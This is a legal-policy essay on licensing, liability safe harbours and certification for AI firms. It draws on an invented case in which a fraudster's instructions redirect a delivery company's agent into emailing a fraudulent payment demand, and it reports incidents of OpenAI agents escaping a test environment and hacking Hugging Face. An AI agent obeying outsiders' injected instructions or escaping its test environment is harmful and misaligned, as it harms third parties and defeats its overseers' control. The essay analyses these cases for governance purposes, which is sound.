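# Licensing and liability safe harbours in the governance of AI deployment

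## How the law treats harm from AI today

Licensing and liability safe harbours are two ways a government can push artificial intelligence (AI) firms to take safety precautions. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, so a firm without one may not operate. A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes legal exposure for those who meet stated conditions. A firm outside it may still operate, but faces greater risk if sued. Governments can also increase the liability of firms that do not meet the conditions. All three approaches require a way to tell which firms qualify. This is usually certification, in which an authorised body finds that a firm or system meets a stated standard. The standard covers the firm's governance infrastructure, meaning its working arrangements for managing risk, such as a safety framework, testing, monitoring, security, incident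 response and the power to halt a system.

California enacted a scheme for independent verifiers of AI firms in September 2026 but left out the liability protection that the original proposal included. A bill in Congress would license verifiers.

Under licensing, a regulator sets conditions that a firm must meet before it can operate. Under liability law, someone who suffers a loss can sue, and a court decides who pays. The prospect of paying gives firms a reason to be careful in advance. A safe harbour combines the two, because a check before any harm changes what the firm owes afterwards.

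Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, favours relying on liability while a technology is new. Sharkey argues in The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* that regulators cannot foresee the risks of a system that keeps changing, and that lawsuits bring out information about failures that regulators can then use. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is less hopeful about lawsuits because AI systems are opaque and several firms contribute to each one, which makes it hard for victims to prove what went wrong. Lawsuits can inform regulators as Sharkey describes only if victims can win, or at least get far enough to see the firm's records.

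### An invented case

Parcelco, a delivery company, answers queries with an AI agent that can look up shipments and send email from the company's address. Parcelco rents the underlying model from Modelco. In AI law, Modelco is the developer (a firm that trains or substantially modifies a model) and Parcelco is the deployer (a firm or body that puts a model or system to use, or offers it to users).

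A fraudster posing as a customs broker gives the agent instructions that lead it to email Ruth Hale, a retired teacher who has never dealt with either company. The email demands $40,000 in import duty on an inheritance. It comes from Parcelco's real address and includes a real tracking number. Hale pays, and the fraudster disappears with the money.

She has a very strong claim against the fraudster, whom nobody can find, so her lawyer considers claims against Parcelco and Modelco. In the United States, most of the relevant law is state law, much of it made by judges, and the answers below vary from state to state.

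### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A victim must prove a lot to establish it, as the free-speech group FIRE points out in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* Hale must prove that each company owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and what the loss was.

The weakest part of the fraud victim's claim is that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Courts commonly ask whether harm to someone in her position was foreseeable, and email fraud is highly foreseeable. But courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, and in many states they are even more reluctant when the victim had no relationship with the defendant and lost only money.

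To show breach, Hale's lawyer has to compare what the companies did with what a careful firm would have done. Parcelco could have stopped the agent from demanding money from strangers, or had an employee approve such emails. Modelco could have tested how easily outsiders can redirect its model. But juries have no settled standard for how much testing is enough, and the defendants hold the test records. The comparison may be unnecessary if a defendant broke a safety statute, because many courts treat the violation itself as the breach, a doctrine called negligence per se. A licensing law could therefore raise liability by creating new statutory duties, even if nobody drafted it for that purpose.

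To prove causation, Hale must show that she would have kept her money but for the breach, and that the breach and the loss are closely enough linked for the law to count. A deliberate crime between the two can break that link. Modelco can also blame the email access that Parcelco gave the agent, while Parcelco can blame the model. Hale can prove the loss itself with one bank statement.

### Product liability

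Hale could bring a product liability claim without having to prove carelessness. In most American states, commercial sellers of defective products are strictly liable, which means they are liable for the harm those defects cause however careful they were. Hale would still have to prove a defect, and the law recognises three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a bottle with a cracked neck. It seldom fits software, where every copy is the same. A design defect makes the whole line unreasonably dangerous, and Hale could argue that an agent that emails payment demands to strangers on an outsider's instructions is badly designed. In many states, though, she would have to show that a safer design was feasible, and the jury would weigh its cost against the risk. That brings back much of the argument about care, so these "strict" liability claims are less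 strict than their name suggests. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk, for instance if Modelco knew how easily outsiders could redirect the model and did not tell Parcelco. The fraudster's misuse does not automatically defeat any of these claims, because makers have to allow for misuse they can foresee. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* lists foreseeable misuse among the theories that plaintiffs are testing in the early AI cases.

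Product liability law traditionally covers products but not services, so product claims over harm from AI depend on whether the AI counts as a product. OpenAI has described its chatbot, ChatGPT, in court filings as a "software based service". If a court agreed, that would end the product claims, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes. A revised European Union directive counts software as a product, while American courts are deciding the question case by case.

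A second objection predates AI. Two foragers relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what it described as safe and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected their suit against the publisher. It reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, though the paper and binding may be. FIRE argues that chatbot output, like those ideas, is not a product, and that developers who face liability for it will block users from whole subjects. The analogy works quite well for a chatbot that gives bad advice on mushrooms, but much less well for Parcelco's agent, which sent a fraudulent demand under the company's name. FIRE acknowledges that an agent acting in the world may raise different issues from a system that supplies information.

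Hale's more ordinary problem is that she was not physically injured. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a suit over gambling addiction, a federal court held in December 2025 that New York law requires physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Under that rule, she would lose her product claim even if the agent were plainly a product. She probably has a better claim in negligence.

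### Who pays, and what a defendant can plead

Suppose Hale wins, and the jury assigns 80% of the blame to the fraudster, 15% to Parcelco and 5% to Modelco. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the whole $40,000 from any one of them. Modelco may have to pay all of it and then try to recover the other two shares from Parcelco and the fraudster. If each party owes only its own share, she collects $6,000 from Parcelco and $2,000 from Modelco, but cannot recover the fraudster's $32,000. States differ on which rule applies and when. The difference matters to developers because the culprit in a misuse case often cannot pay.

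A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the court must draw unless the other side disproves it. If the law presumed carelessness whenever a company's agent sent a fraudulent demand, Hale would not need to know how the agent worked, and Parcelco would have to prove that it had taken care. Tran describes European reforms and proposals that shift the burden of proof towards developers and deployers in this way. A presumption can also favour the firm. A court might presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and leave Hale to show otherwise.

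An affirmative defence defeats an otherwise valid claim if the defendant proves the facts it rests on. A firm might plead that it met the regulator's requirements (the regulatory compliance defence), though in an ordinary negligence case compliance usually counts only as evidence of care. Legislatures can also remove defences. California bars AI companies from pleading that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a suit in which the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose cite that law.

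Internet companies have long had stronger protection under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that Section 230 is generally acknowledged not to cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps to produce the content. Here the agent wrote the email, though Parcelco could reply that the fraudster supplied the instructions.

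Under pre-emption, federal law displaces state law, which can remove a claim before any court weighs the facts. This already happens to most product claims over medical devices that passed full federal review. How much state law is displaced depends on the wording of the statute. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, so that it would displace only less stringent state AI laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

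### The suits of 2025 and 2026

FIRE cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* set the pattern. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a role-play chatbot on the Character.AI app and died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

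On May 21, 2025, the judge let nearly all of the suit against Character Technologies proceed. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes this passage as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product. The company had also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the analysis behind that decision as cursory.

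For Modelco, the most important part of the order concerns Google. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing infrastructure to the app. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component part because, on those allegations, it had "substantially participated" in integrating its models. A developer that only rents out a model and doesn't help build the customer's agent fits that description less well than Google did.

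*Garcia* does not carry much weight as precedent, because a single trial judge ruled on untested allegations and no other court has to follow the order. Mondaq's article on generative AI claims says the order leaves the product question open, which is hard to reconcile with the order's wording but fair as a comment on its authority. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms and with no admission of liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective.

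The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a state court is jointly handling twelve suits over ChatGPT. The motion to join them described eight suits, five of them for wrongful death, with victims aged 16 to 48. In four of the eight, the plaintiffs plead negligence per se based on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). More suits followed in October, and families were still litigating in that court in early December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

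The cases closest to Hale's involve people harmed by a chatbot's user. Survivors and families of victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI in federal court. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI says it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The company has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI moved again to dismiss them in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

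Seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, make stronger claims about what the company knew. The families allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI replies that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). If the families win on this point, it would complicate certification, because a firm that monitors its users closely learns more about them, and that knowledge may create duties that a less watchful firm avoids.

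Fewer suits concern money or reputation. In July 2026 Google was ordered to defend a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for what it spent dealing with meritless legal filings that someone else prepared with AI. The Nippon Life case is the closest match to Hale's position, because the insurer is a third party that lost money through another person's use of a model.

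None of these suits has produced a jury verdict, so lawyers cite one from a social media case instead. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child, and assigned 70% of it to Meta, Instagram's owner. It was the first jury to treat social media apps as defective products, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In June the trial judge upheld the verdict on the ground that the harm came from the apps' design and not their content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) predicts that AI plaintiffs will use the same distinction. The award is less than an hour of Meta's profit, which The Nation puts at roughly $165 million a day. The larger financial risk comes from thousands of similar claims. Meta and Google, which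 owns YouTube, have both said they will appeal.

States have also sued AI companies. Kentucky sued Character Technologies early in 2026. On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety, and Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

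California sued OpenAI on November 16 over a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He is suing for unfair competition, which covers misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and that the state is singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

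In his suit against OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI, by its own account, lost control of agents during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty for the two named defendants would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. One violation for each of a million misled users would bring it to $5 billion. No court has ruled on the claims or on how to count violations.

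### What remains unsettled

Appeal courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech. Such questions will probably reach them before the end of the decade, according to National Law Review's article on the San Francisco cases. For misuse cases like Hale's, it probably matters more whether a developer owes any duty to a stranger harmed by a criminal using its model. The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits may bring the first answers, but even a win for those plaintiffs would not settle her claim, because they suffered physical harm and she lost money. Congress could also legislate, and senators of both parties have pressed for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

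A safe harbour is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so this uncertainty makes its value uncertain too. Suppose the same trick works on 10,000 people, each of whom loses $40,000. If courts hold that Modelco owes strangers no duty, protection from their negligence claims saves Modelco only its legal fees. If courts hold that it does owe them a duty and make it jointly liable with the fraudster, the same protection saves it up to $400 million. If the protection covers only private negligence claims, a state can still sue Modelco for calling its model safe.

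## Licences and the thresholds that trigger them

A licensing requirement differs from other controls on AI because it keeps a model off the market while its safety is uncertain. Suppose a developer, Modelco, finishes a new model and the safety tests are ambiguous. If the law requires a licence, Modelco can't release the model until a regulator approves it, and the regulator may refuse. Under the other controls, Modelco can go ahead. Registration requires it to identify itself to the government, and disclosure requires it to publish its test results, even unfavourable ones. In an audit, an outsider checks whether Modelco follows its own safety rules, or whether those rules are any good. Emergency suspension takes a model off the market, but only after the government notices a danger and acts.

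An official can refuse a complete and honest application for a licence, but not one for registration. A car owner can register a car by filling in a form, but a learner driver must also pass a test to get a licence. Registration can still look like a licence on paper, because a law may forbid a firm to operate until it has registered.

### How the idea developed

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license models above a certain capability level. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that regulators need to be involved early because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards and a register to show governments what developers were doing. Licensing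 was the strongest of the several enforcement methods they considered. They also suggested 10^26 training operations as a possible simple trigger, a figure that several American bills now use.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. These conditions concern how the firm is run more than any single model. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) instead outlined a system for approving individual models, as regulators do with drugs. A developer would need one approval to begin a very large training run and another to deploy the resulting model. The main obstacles Salvador identified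 include testing models reliably and deciding what a model must demonstrate before deployment.

Congress has enacted neither scheme, and its members have since moved towards disclosure and outside assessment. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They split up the draft and introduced its main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* treats those seven weeks as remarkably quick for Congress.

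### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The count includes fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model. If a chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

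Revenue and spending then sort developers into tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register |
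| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The revenue and spending figures include affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the thresholds by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. Most breaches carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

From the second tier up, a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it on the ground that a model is dangerous. A firm that fails to register owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is a small sum for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI, but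 the Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance.

The bill would license verifiers rather than developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) after finding that they are independent of the industry and that their methods are adequate. An IVO assesses whether, with a very large developer's safeguards in place, its models' expected benefits exceed their catastrophic risk. After a bad report, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion of that plan. The model can stay on sale throughout. The bill sets no penalty for a bad report as such, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. An IVO therefore cannot refuse Modelco permission to operate. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary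 of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Ruth Hale's $40,000 loss is far below this threshold. Even 10,000 frauds like hers would total only $400 million, and they would probably count as separate incidents.

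The Secretary can suspend the training, internal use or release of a model by any frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Modelco on March 1. Modelco has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order lapses by April 15, after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, so one issued on April 15 would run until July 14. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

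The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. No court can review the provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. Defying either order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully can bring ten years in prison.

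How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", where "present or impending" describes the risk rather than the harm. On a literal reading, a model meets this definition as soon as the risk exists, even if the harm is years away. A court might well insist on something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Commerce would have an argument for acting early.

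Pre-emption was the most contested part of the July text. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors had in mind California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The wording also covers any state rule on catastrophic risk that requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The July text would therefore neither license models nor let states license them on those grounds. State laws on deployers, children and government purchasing would survive, as would laws of general application, which probably include ordinary negligence and product liability.

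Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the pre-emption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. Such a route matters a good deal in a scheme that relies on firms to report their own incidents. The June draft had whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, and would have limited pre-emption to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, attacks even that limit as "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His objection is stronger against the July text, which sets no end date for pre-emption.

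### Who could halt a model

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The threshold for halting a model is almost the same as in the House bill, at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The main difference is that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

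The House bill lets Commerce stop the model first and defend its decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft requires it to persuade a judge while the model is still running. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. That seems right, though the delay may be short, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Evidence is probably the larger obstacle, because Commerce would have to convince a judge when it knew least about the danger.

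A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require firms to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

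The federal government has already halted models without any of these laws. Anthropic cut off access to two models on June 12, 2026, because of US export control restrictions, and restored it on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an order under the Act. Officials who cited another reason could still use export controls, and to challenge this, a developer would have to prove in court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive.

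### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that Obernolte, one of its sponsors, was hoping in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On November 19, Trahan, another sponsor, released a summary of a rewritten version and promised the text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to the Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

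Besides leaving stricter state laws in place, the rewrite would expand incident reporting and add audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). All House bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to start again.

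Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft in early November. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risk. Lieu is also working on a testing and audit bill that would let states go further.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Neither is the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, so any law will probably need President Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in AI legislation in both parties but calls its scope and timing uncertain. The White House has opposed even a Utah bill by Fiefia that required safety plans and incident reports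 but no licence. In February it called the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### China's assessment and filing

China has come closer to licensing than the United States. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the filing, and in practice a company needs their acceptance before it launches, so the filing works as a licence for public services.

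The national technical requirements set unusually concrete tests. They call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, from which assessors draw at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. Most of the testing concerns content, including political content. Hundreds of services have passed, so a government can evidently require tests before release without closing the market. This is much weaker evidence that such tests would catch dangerous abilities, because an assessor can grade a sentence more easily than a model's capacity to help build a weapon.

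The Chinese rule also has no compute threshold, because it applies to services offered to the public. A company must file for a small public chatbot but not for a far more capable model that it uses only internally. Many services built on an already filed model need only a lighter registration, so most of the burden falls on the model's developer.

### What should trigger the duties

Three hypothetical firms show how much the choice of trigger affects who needs a licence. Modelco has $40 billion in revenue and $60 billion in AI spending over three years. Sprig is a start-up that has trained one model with 2×10^26 operations, which cost about $280 million at the prices assumed earlier. It has spent $400 million in all and earned $20 million. Knockwell, a deployer, tests the security of corporate networks. It takes a model trained with 4×10^25 operations, gives it a little extra training and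 connects it to hacking tools, producing a system that is very good at breaking into computers.

| Trigger | Modelco | Sprig | Knockwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | All tiers of duties | Lowest tier only | Outside |
| Anthropic's June framework | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| China's test of service to the public | Covered if it serves the public there | Covered if it serves the public there | Outside, since its clients are companies |
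| A measured test of hacking ability | Probably covered | Depends on the result | Covered |

Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, without anyone having to agree on what the model can do. But it is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given skill halves every year, a skill that takes 10^26 operations today will take 2.5×10^25 in two years, well below the threshold. The House bill requires the Under Secretary to consider such efficiency gains when reviewing the thresholds, but allows only increases. Efficiency gains will usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold, which officials could not do without going back to Congress.

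The compute rule can also apply too broadly. Suppose Knockwell had started from a freely available model trained with 2×10^26 operations. The bill counts the original training run along with any fine-tuning, so an afternoon's extra training could arguably make Knockwell a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report and give notice of incidents for a model it had barely changed. The European Union's guidance deals with this by treating a firm that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. This exempts firms that make small adaptations, including Knockwell, even when the adaptation is what makes the model dangerous.

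Thresholds based on the firm measure whether it can afford the duties, but they are a poor measure of danger. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by requiring both revenue and spending. Suppose investors give Sprig $8 billion and it spends all of it on training without selling anything new. Its revenue stays at $20 million, so it remains in the lowest tier, with no compulsory safety framework, audit or verifier. It is better to require only one of the two, as Anthropic's June framework does. According to Baker Botts, that framework applies to developers of very large models once their yearly AI revenue passes $500 million or their yearly AI research spending passes $1 billion, so Sprig's spending would bring it under the framework.

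The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It covers a system only if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Sprig's model meets the cost threshold but not the earnings threshold. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a firm has not offered to others. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, covers internal use.

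Only a capability threshold reliably picks out Knockwell, because no other kind depends on what the system can do. Under the text of the FRONTIER Act, who is covered depends on compute and money, although Saxena describes the Act as setting duties by capability. Capability matters later, when large developers choose their own risk thresholds and test their models against them. If capability were the legal trigger, someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied. Testing every adapted model in the country would be infeasible, and a firm that tested carelessly might find nothing and conclude that it was exempt.

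A sensible law would probably use compute or spending to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what else they must do. European law partly does this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, lets the developer argue otherwise, and lets the European Commission designate smaller models based on their capabilities. The model Knockwell started from would fall under the presumption, so its developer would at least have to consider how outsiders might adapt it. For Knockwell itself, rules on the use of hacking tools look more promising than any threshold for developers, and the FRONTIER Act leaves states free to write them.

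### The case against licensing

Licensing tends to favour firms that are already large. If a licence cost $20 million a year in tests, staff and paperwork, it would equal about 0.15% of Modelco's annual revenue and three times Sprig's. Keith reported a related complaint from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, who expects conflicting state rules to burden smaller businesses most. The usual reply is to exempt small firms. In a sponsor's statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that tying the duties to heavy AI spending lets smaller innovators get on with building. An exemption spares small firms the cost, but a start-up's model could then get less scrutiny than a large firm's while being just as dangerous. Public funding for tests would be a better answer, but none of these bills provides it.

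Incumbents may also shape the rules. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made many people suspicious for this reason, and Anthropic would be among the firms regulated by the bill it drafted. This conflict of interest is a good reason to read the draft closely, but weak evidence that it is wrong. Anthropic's thresholds would spare Sprig and burden Anthropic, whereas a firm trying to keep out start-ups would do the opposite. The limit on the government's power to halt a model deserves more suspicion, since every large developer gains from it.

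A licensing office could also become a political weapon. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before export restrictions forced it to suspend its models. Whatever the reasons for either step, an official who can withhold a licence can pressure a firm without giving a public reason. Anthropic proposes requiring a judge's involvement. The House bill requires written findings, puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing and sends a copy of each order to Congress. These protections would help, but most of them come after the model is offline. Licensing may also face a constitutional problem. If courts decide that a model's output is speech, requiring permission before release would resemble a prior restraint, which American courts seldom allow.

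Weak tests are a more serious problem for licensing than for the alternatives. A regulator must either grant or refuse a licence, and no test can yet show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. A licence based on a weak test may even do harm if customers take it as proof of safety. The House bill avoids this yes-or-no decision, but its standard, that expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, involves at least as much guesswork. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that Modelco makes the same decision on the same poor evidence every time it releases a model, and has more to gain from saying yes. Poor tests are therefore a good reason to limit licences to a few dangers that regulators know how to measure, and to let regulators revise them, rather than approve models as safe in general.

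That reply depends on being able to undo a mistake, which is impossible once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment and a public report, but the developer can publish the report and the weights on the same day. A later emergency order would bind the developer and those acting with it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the files. The best argument for a true licence is that, for open weights, only a decision made before release works.

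Licensing open-weight models would impose the greatest burden, because academic researchers and small companies rely on models they can inspect and adapt. A licence required only for releasing weights above a tested level of danger would not affect most of them. But it would not stop a developer abroad from publishing a similar model, so the protection would last only as long as the licensed firms stayed ahead of foreign competitors.

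## What is certified and who does the certifying

A licensing office or a court seldom has the staff to examine an AI system in depth, so it relies on a certifier's finding. That finding could cover a model's test results, a firm's governance infrastructure, or one deployment in its setting. Suppose Modelco held a certificate when Parcelco's agent emailed Ruth Hale. If the certifier had tested the model only on biological weapons, the certificate would be irrelevant to her loss.

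### Models, firms and deployments

To certify test results, a certifier needs the exact version of the model on sale, the tests and the scores. It should also have a version without safeguards, to learn what the model could do if they failed. The certificate is precise but soon out of date. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already adjust their models almost weekly. If Modelco updates its model every week and testing takes three weeks, customers will be using a version three updates newer than the one tested by the time the certificate arrives.

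Most of those updates will be harmless, and recertifying after each one would be wasteful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes materially. The paper acknowledges that auditors have not yet agreed on how large a change should count as material.

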